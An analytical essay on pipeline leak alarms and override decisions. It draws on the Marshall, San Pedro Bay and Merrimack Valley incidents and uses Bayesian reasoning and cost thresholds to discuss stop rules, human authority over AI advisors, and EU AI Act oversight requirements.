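The analyst's advice at Marshall consisted of one explanation and one recommendation. Staff could have done more with the following, all of which was available by the 6:35 a.m. call:

| Part of the advice | What it would have said at Marshall |
|---|---|
| Rival explanations | The line has a vapour pocket, or it has ruptured |
| Reading that separates them | Pressure downstream of Marshall, which should recover once enough oil has gone in to fill the pocket |
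| Suspect inputs | The transmitters at Niles, which were behind closed valves |
| Evidence independent of the leak-detection model's calculation | Almost no pressure at Marshall, and far less oil arriving at Sarnia than entering the line |

Staff had estimated that about 160,000 gallons drained out of the line during the shutdown. In the first restart, they pumped in about 420,000 gallons and received about 70,000 at the far end. Even if the missing oil had refilled the whole drained volume, about 190,000 gallons would still have been unaccounted for.

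The analyst said this oil had packed into 137 miles of pipe. An advisor could have checked that explanation too. That length of pipe holds about 25.6 million gallons. Assuming, as a rough estimate, that oil compresses and steel stretches enough to fit 0.001 percent more oil for each extra pound per square inch, the average pressure would have had to rise by more than 700 pounds per square inch to fit another 190,000 gallons. The line's maximum operating pressure was 624, and the pressure at Marshall was close to zero. Unless the estimate of the drained oil was badly wrong, most of the missing oil was no longer in the pipe.

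A person could do this calculation in a few minutes without a language model. An AI advisor would help by doing it every time without being asked. Ordinary software that staff can inspect should do the arithmetic, and the language model should explain the result.

Advice should also make clear whether it contains new evidence. The analysts based their diagnosis on the same leak-detection model that had raised the alarm, so it was a second interpretation of the same data. During the morning, control-room staff told an electrician, the regional manager and a caller from Bay City by telephone that the line had column separation. An AI advisor that read transcripts of these calls could easily count them as several sources agreeing, though they all relied on the analysts. The advisor should trace each statement to the instrument or calculation behind it and count statements with the same origin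 once.

If the advisor reads the leak-detection model's alarm and reports a probable leak, the control room still has only one piece of evidence. A separate pressure gauge or a technician at the site would add another. The electrician who inspected the Marshall station that morning found no oil, but his report covered only the station, and the break was about 0.6 miles downstream. Advice that listed which stretch of pipe each check had covered would have shown that nobody had yet looked there.

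## When people should override, and on what evidence

Advice about an alarm helps only if someone has the time and means to act on it, as staff did at Marshall. The control-room operator monitoring the Merrimack Valley had neither.

### How much time people had

The timeline in the NTSB report on the Merrimack Valley shows how the time passed on 13 September 2018:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the rise began |
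|---|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | Pressure in the network starts to jump | 0 |
| 4:04 | First high-pressure alarm, at South Lawrence | 7 |
| 4:06 | Control-room operator telephones a technician | 9 |
| 4:08 | Andover alarm shows pressure at the maximum allowed | 11 |
| 4:11 | Lawrence fire department receives its first notification | 14 |
| 4:16 | Technician reports smoke and explosions in the distance | 19 |
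| 4:30 | Another technician hears gas rushing through the Winthrop Avenue regulators, turns them down and isolates them | 33 |

Seven minutes passed before the first alarm, and the control-room operator took two minutes to respond to it. It took another 24 minutes to travel and to check 14 stations for the one that was letting in too much gas. Some fires had probably started before the first call to the fire department.

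Letting the control room close stations remotely would have helped only a limited amount. By 4:06 p.m. the operator knew that the pressure was high at two points, but not which station was causing it. Closing all 14 stations would have cut off more than 8,000 customers based on two alarms.

People can prevent serious harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

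In the Merrimack Valley, people needed 33 minutes to intervene and had at most 14. A faster decision would have saved only two minutes. A fault like this needs automatic protection at the station, such as a shutoff valve that senses pressure in a different main from the one the regulator uses.

At Marshall, the leak alarm came within about five minutes of the rupture, and the control-room operator could stop the pumps from the console. Staff spent nearly all of the 17 hours deciding whether the pipe had broken, and once they accepted that it had, they closed the valves in one minute. People could not have prevented the spill, but they had ample time to limit it.

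According to the NTSB, an abnormally low pressure on the San Pedro Bay pipeline would automatically stop all the pumps in less than five seconds, while staff had to respond to alarms for smaller leaks. This division is sensible because a small leak does its damage over hours, but it still depends on people stopping the pumps when they cannot be sure there is a leak.

### How likely a rupture was

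Enbridge's leak-detection analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift in 2010, according to the NTSB, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 calls a year. The agency's report names four Enbridge ruptures between 1991 and 2010, so suppose one happens every five years. The chance that a given call concerns a rupture, before anyone looks at the readings, is then between 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 15,300, or less than 0.02 percent.

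Accuracy is a useless measure of an analyst or an AI advisor in this job, because an analyst who blamed every alarm on a harmless cause without checking would be right at least 99.98 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should change the estimate:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the pipe has ruptured ÷ chance of the evidence if it hasn't)

By 5:00 a.m., less than a fifth of the oil pumped into Line 6B had reached Sarnia. Suppose that 90 percent of ruptures would produce a shortfall that large, but only 1 in 500 harmless alarms would. The shortfall then multiplies the odds of a rupture by 450, which raises the probability to between 3 and 7 percent.

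On these invented figures, a harmless cause was still much more likely than a rupture, so the staff's belief in column separation was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Their worse mistake was treating "probably not a leak" as reason enough to keep pumping.

The starting estimate also depends on which alarms one counts. The network-wide figure includes lines where column separation was common, but Line 6B had only three leak alarms from that cause in the previous year. The line dates from 1969, so an estimate for it might assume one rupture in 40 years and three harmless alarms a year. The chance that an alarm means a rupture is then about 1 in 120, and the shortfall raises it to 79 percent. Harmless alarms from other causes, such as faulty instruments, would lower both figures.

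An AI advisor trained on alarms from the whole network could make the same mistake and apply the network average to an unusual line. Developers should check its estimates separately for each line and for startups, shutdowns and steady running.

### Eight alarms from one system

All eight alarms at San Pedro Bay came from the same software and largely the same instruments, so a faulty meter that triggered one alarm would probably trigger another at the next restart. The seven alarms after the first therefore added less evidence of a leak than independent alarms would have. If each had been independent and five times as likely with a leak as without one, those seven would have multiplied the odds of a leak by about 78,000.

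The ratio that matters for a repeated alarm is:

chance of another alarm, given a leak and the alarms so far ÷ chance of another alarm, given no leak and the alarms so far

If those chances are 95 and 90 percent, seven more alarms multiply the odds by only about 1.5, so counting alarms is a poor way to decide. A repeated alarm is much stronger evidence if someone has first changed something that should have stopped it.

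At about 8:00 p.m. a superintendent rebooted the leak-detection system, and the alarm returned ten minutes after the next restart. At 9:12 the control-room operator restarted a pump and switched to another flow meter, and the alarm returned at 9:23. After midnight the crew compared the flows at the two ends of the pipeline by hand.

Suppose they had first put the chance of a leak at 1 percent and divided the other 99 percent equally among a software fault, a faulty meter and excess water in the oil. Suppose also that each test had a one in ten chance of giving the result it did if the cause it checked for was the real one. The hand comparison checked for both a software fault and excess water, but it still used the flow meters.

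| After | Leak | Software fault | Faulty meter | Excess water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| Alarm returns after the reboot | 1 percent | 5 percent | 47 percent | 47 percent |
| Alarm returns with another meter | 2 percent | 8 percent | 8 percent | 81 percent |
| Hand comparison shows missing oil | 13 percent | 4 percent | 42 percent | 42 percent |

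Ruling out one harmless cause mostly makes the other harmless causes more likely, so a crew can disprove several explanations and still have another one available. Eliminating causes one by one is a good way to find a fault but a bad way to decide whether to keep pumping, because even the initial 1 percent chance of a dangerous cause may be enough to justify a stop.

### The probability that justifies stopping

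Let p be the probability of a leak. Let C_stop be the cost of a needless stop and C_leak the extra damage from continuing to pump into a broken pipe. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop, because the stop is wasted only if the pipe is sound. Continuing has an expected cost of p × C_leak. The two are equal at:

p = C_stop / (C_stop + C_leak)

Above that probability, stopping is cheaper. These costs are illustrative, but the Marshall spill gives some idea of the scale. Its cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012, and 81 percent of the oil escaped during the two restarts. Cost is not proportional to the volume spilled, since the much smaller San Pedro Bay spill did an estimated $160 million of damage.

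| Decision | Cost of a needless stop | Extra cost of continuing | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an oil line | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2 percent |
| Close one gas station of 14 | $50,000 | $500 million | 0.01 percent |
| Shut down a whole gas network in winter | $20 million | $500 million | 3.8 percent |

Given these costs, staff at Marshall should have stopped the line once the chance of a leak passed 0.2 percent. Based on the shortfall, it was 3 percent or more. On the 6:35 a.m. call, the supervisor asked whether the cause was a leak or column separation, which favours the more likely cause. It would have been better to ask whether anyone could put the chance of a leak below 0.2 percent, and nobody on the call could have.

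Stops that cause little disruption and are easy to undo are also valuable because they lower this threshold. If a utility can close one station on its gas network without affecting customers, it can act on far weaker evidence than if its only option is to shut down the whole network.

### Why stop rules use a clock

Few people can estimate small probabilities during an incident. A stop rule such as Enbridge's 10-minute limit lets them follow a decision made in advance.

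A short wait is reasonable because a single alarm is weak evidence. At the rate oil was entering Line 6B, ten minutes of pumping would put 66,000 gallons into a broken pipe, which would cost about $60 million to clean up at Marshall's average cost per gallon. With a 1 in 5,800 chance of a rupture, the expected cost of waiting is about $10,000.

Suppose that after ten minutes, 98 percent of harmless alarms have cleared or had their cause confirmed, while alarms from ruptures continue. The chance that a remaining alarm means a rupture is then 50 times higher, at about 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Another hour of pumping would have an expected cost of $1.2 million to $3.1 million, which is now more than the cost of stopping. The ten minutes must include only time with the pumps running, because the first alarm at Marshall cleared when the oil stopped moving.

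Staff tend to lose confidence in a rule like this as they gain experience with it. On the same assumptions, staff across the network would make 23 to 61 needless stops a year and see one real rupture in five years. Someone who exceeds the limit will nearly always find that the pressure recovers. Each recovery looks like evidence that the rule is too strict, although we would expect hundreds of them even if the rule is worth keeping.

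Exceptions weaken the rule further if a leak can produce the conditions for using them. If nine ruptures in ten look like column separation, an exception for column separation removes nine-tenths of the protection. It also prevents many needless stops, so the monthly figures will improve. An exception is safer if it depends on something staff recorded before the alarm, such as a work order to drain the line.

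### What false alarms do to people

Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, not worrying when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed events reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, where people did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Automation prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Automation prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

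Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. In a control room where one alarm in several thousand is a rupture, operators who did this would ignore nearly every alarm and would probably miss the rupture.

False alarms do not always lead people at work to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied records from US air traffic centres where almost half of the collision alerts were false (*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, 2009). They found no sign that staff at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones. But those staff could check each alert against the aircraft on their radar screens, and true alerts were common. Enbridge's staff had neither advantage, so the laboratory results are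 probably the better guide to Marshall.

The American Petroleum Institute's standard, as the NTSB quotes it, warns that too many alarms damage a leak-detection system's credibility and may make staff complacent. Beta's procedure required staff to identify and analyse false alarms every month. These reviews are useful only if they lead to fewer false alarms or a quicker way of checking them.

The absence of a leak alarm is weak evidence that a pipe is sound. In their review for PHMSA, Shaw and colleagues found that control rooms were the first to identify only about 17 percent of releases from US liquid pipelines between 2010 and mid-2012. Field staff, contractors and the public found most of the others, which explains why Enbridge's regional manager expected a leak to be reported by telephone. Many of these releases were too small for the software to detect, so the figure does not show how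 often control rooms miss large ruptures.

### The risks of needless shutdowns

Stopping a pipeline can be dangerous. Line 6B broke during a shutdown, just after the holding pressure at Stockbridge rose from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The pipe already had deep cracks, but stopping a line changes its pressure, and repeated changes make cracks grow. Every stop also leads to a restart, when harmless leak alarms are most common. On a gas network, a shutdown puts out pilot lights and can leave people without heat.

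C_stop should include these risks. If one needless stop in 10,000 caused a $500 million rupture, the average cost of a stop would rise by $50,000, which would hardly change the threshold. If one in 100 did, the average cost would rise by $5 million and the threshold would rise to about 1.2 percent. That would still justify stopping for the shortfall at Marshall, but not for every alarm that lasted ten minutes.

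At $1 million each, 23 to 61 needless stops a year cost $23 million to $61 million. If the rule prevents one $500 million loss every five years, it saves an average of $100 million a year. But if only 95 percent of harmless alarms cleared in time, there could be as many as 153 needless stops a year, which would cost more than the rule saved. The $100 million figure somewhat overstates the savings, because staff would recognise some ruptures without a rule.

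The objection is therefore a good reason to tune alarms well and to avoid stopping more abruptly than necessary, but a much weaker reason to let staff restart a line with a large unexplained shortfall. By then, most of the disruption from stopping has already happened, and waiting for a proper check adds only delay.

### What a person needs in order to override

A person who suspects a fault needs a working command that does not depend on the equipment in doubt. The morning after the Marshall rupture, the control room had lost communication with a downstream valve, so a plan that relied on closing it would have failed.

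A person deciding whether to override the automation also needs evidence from outside it. A screen that shows only the controller's reading and explanation gives them no reason to disagree with the controller. In the Merrimack Valley, a useful display would have shown the sensed pressure at each station beside the pressure in the live mains. That would also have shown which station to close.

Staff must be able to stop the pipeline without proving there is a leak. Enbridge formally allowed this, but the permission had little effect once the operator left the diagnosis to the analyst.

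The Sarnia terminal operator had some of the best evidence but the least influence. He could watch Line 6B on his own display, and he reacted with disbelief when the line's operator told him shortly after 7:00 a.m. that they would restart it. But the analyst had dismissed his concern about a leak, and the terminal operator was busy with other problems, so he let it drop.

The terminal operator had to open valves to receive the oil, so the restart already needed his cooperation. Enbridge could also have required his agreement. Suppose five people take part in a restart and each has a 30 percent chance of objecting if the pipe is leaking. If any one of them can block the restart, there is an 83 percent chance that someone will. If each also has a 2 percent chance of objecting when the pipe is sound, they would delay about one in ten safe restarts. Colleagues influence each other, so the benefit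 would be smaller, especially if they have all heard the same diagnosis.

The NTSB found that Enbridge's operators, analysts, shift leads and supervisors did not train together. Instructors played the other roles in simulations. The agency recommended team training like that of airline crews, who practise leading and following as well as technical skills. Exercises for a control room with an AI advisor should include cases where the advisor confidently gives a wrong answer and a junior person notices.

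Restarting should require more than stopping does:

| | To stop | To restart |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anyone taking part in the operation | The control-room operator and a supervisor, once they have answered every objection |
| Evidence | An abnormal reading that nobody has explained in time | A check that could have found the leak and does not depend on the suspect readings |
| If doubt remains | Stop | Stay stopped |
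| Plan | Close the valves that the procedure lists | Write down the expected readings and the time at which pumping will end if they do not appear |

Beta already had a suitable threshold for the plan. Its manual leak check, written for communications breakdowns, defined a significant difference as 5 percent over an hour or 1.5 percent over 24 hours.

### Legal authority in the United States

Federal control-room rules (49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids) require companies to define a control-room operator's authority and responsibilities in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. They must also define who else may direct or supersede the operator's technical actions. The rules do not set a probability threshold or a time limit for stopping a pipeline, so a company can comply and still leave its staff unsure how much evidence they need.

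A company that installs an AI advisor should state in one document that the advisor may not overrule anyone, and whether an operator who stops the line against its recommendation has to justify the decision. If operators have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the advisor, they will have a reason to agree with it.

A 2022 PHMSA rule requires companies to close valves on certain new and replaced pipelines within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. At Marshall, staff did not identify the rupture until Consumers Energy called, so such a limit would have started 17 hours late. A limit that started at the first unexplained reading would have been more useful.

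### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among these the safety components of critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. Annex III of the Act covers safety components used "in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity" but does not mention oil pipelines, so that entry might not cover an AI advisor in a European equivalent of Enbridge's control room.

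The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. As reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the definition includes a component that fulfils a safety function and one whose failure endangers people or property. A safety filter on a gas regulator would fit the first description. A learned controller that only saves energy could fit the second if a bad command could overpressure homes. An AI advisor that only explains alarms is harder to classify, because a person would have to act on its mistake before it affected the pipe.

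Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties match much of what was missing at Marshall, but they leave out two things that the Merrimack Valley needed. One is protection against faults that do their damage before people notice them, when a stop button is of little use. The other is a measurement independent of the AI system, which Article 14 does not specifically require. Without one, the overseer may see the same wrong reading that the system is using. A gas utility would also have to work out how to halt safely, since closing the valve, leaving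 it open and holding it still can each be dangerous.

The original law's compliance deadline of August 2026 has moved to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* lists critical infrastructure under the December 2027 deadline. A learned controller sold as part of a regulated product might fall under the later one.

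Some systems may never have to comply because, as Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the deadline unless someone significantly modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A utility could install a controller in 2027 and keep using it for years while crews replaced the mains around it. Moving a main can make the AI system's readings wrong, but it does not count as modifying the system.

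### Who may override an AI system's stop

The right to override an AI system usually means the right to stop it or ignore its advice. The harder case is when the system has stopped the pipeline and the staff want to keep it running. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the power to reverse a high-risk system's output, including a stop, but it does not seem to require that reversing a stop be as easy as ordering one.

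A utility could let the control-room operator reverse most of a learned controller's commands, such as a pump speed or a setpoint within the normal range, without anyone else's approval. Overriding a protective stop should meet the same conditions as a restart. The operator and a supervisor would both have to agree, after a check that did not use the readings that triggered the stop. A supervisor who is also responsible for meeting the delivery schedule is a poor choice.

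Neither of them should be able to clear the stop by offering another explanation for the alarm. "The model is unreliable at startup" may well be true, but it is a reason to get a different measurement. No AI system should have the authority to restart a line that another AI system has stopped.

Waiting is sometimes more dangerous than overriding, such as when a false stop cuts off gas on a freezing night or water during a fire. Staff may then need to restore supply before anyone can finish a field check. They can do it with less risk through a different station, at reduced flow, with someone watching a gauge on the live main and ready to close the valve. The utility should decide in advance which situations qualify, because during an incident almost any stop can seem like an emergency to the people waiting for gas.
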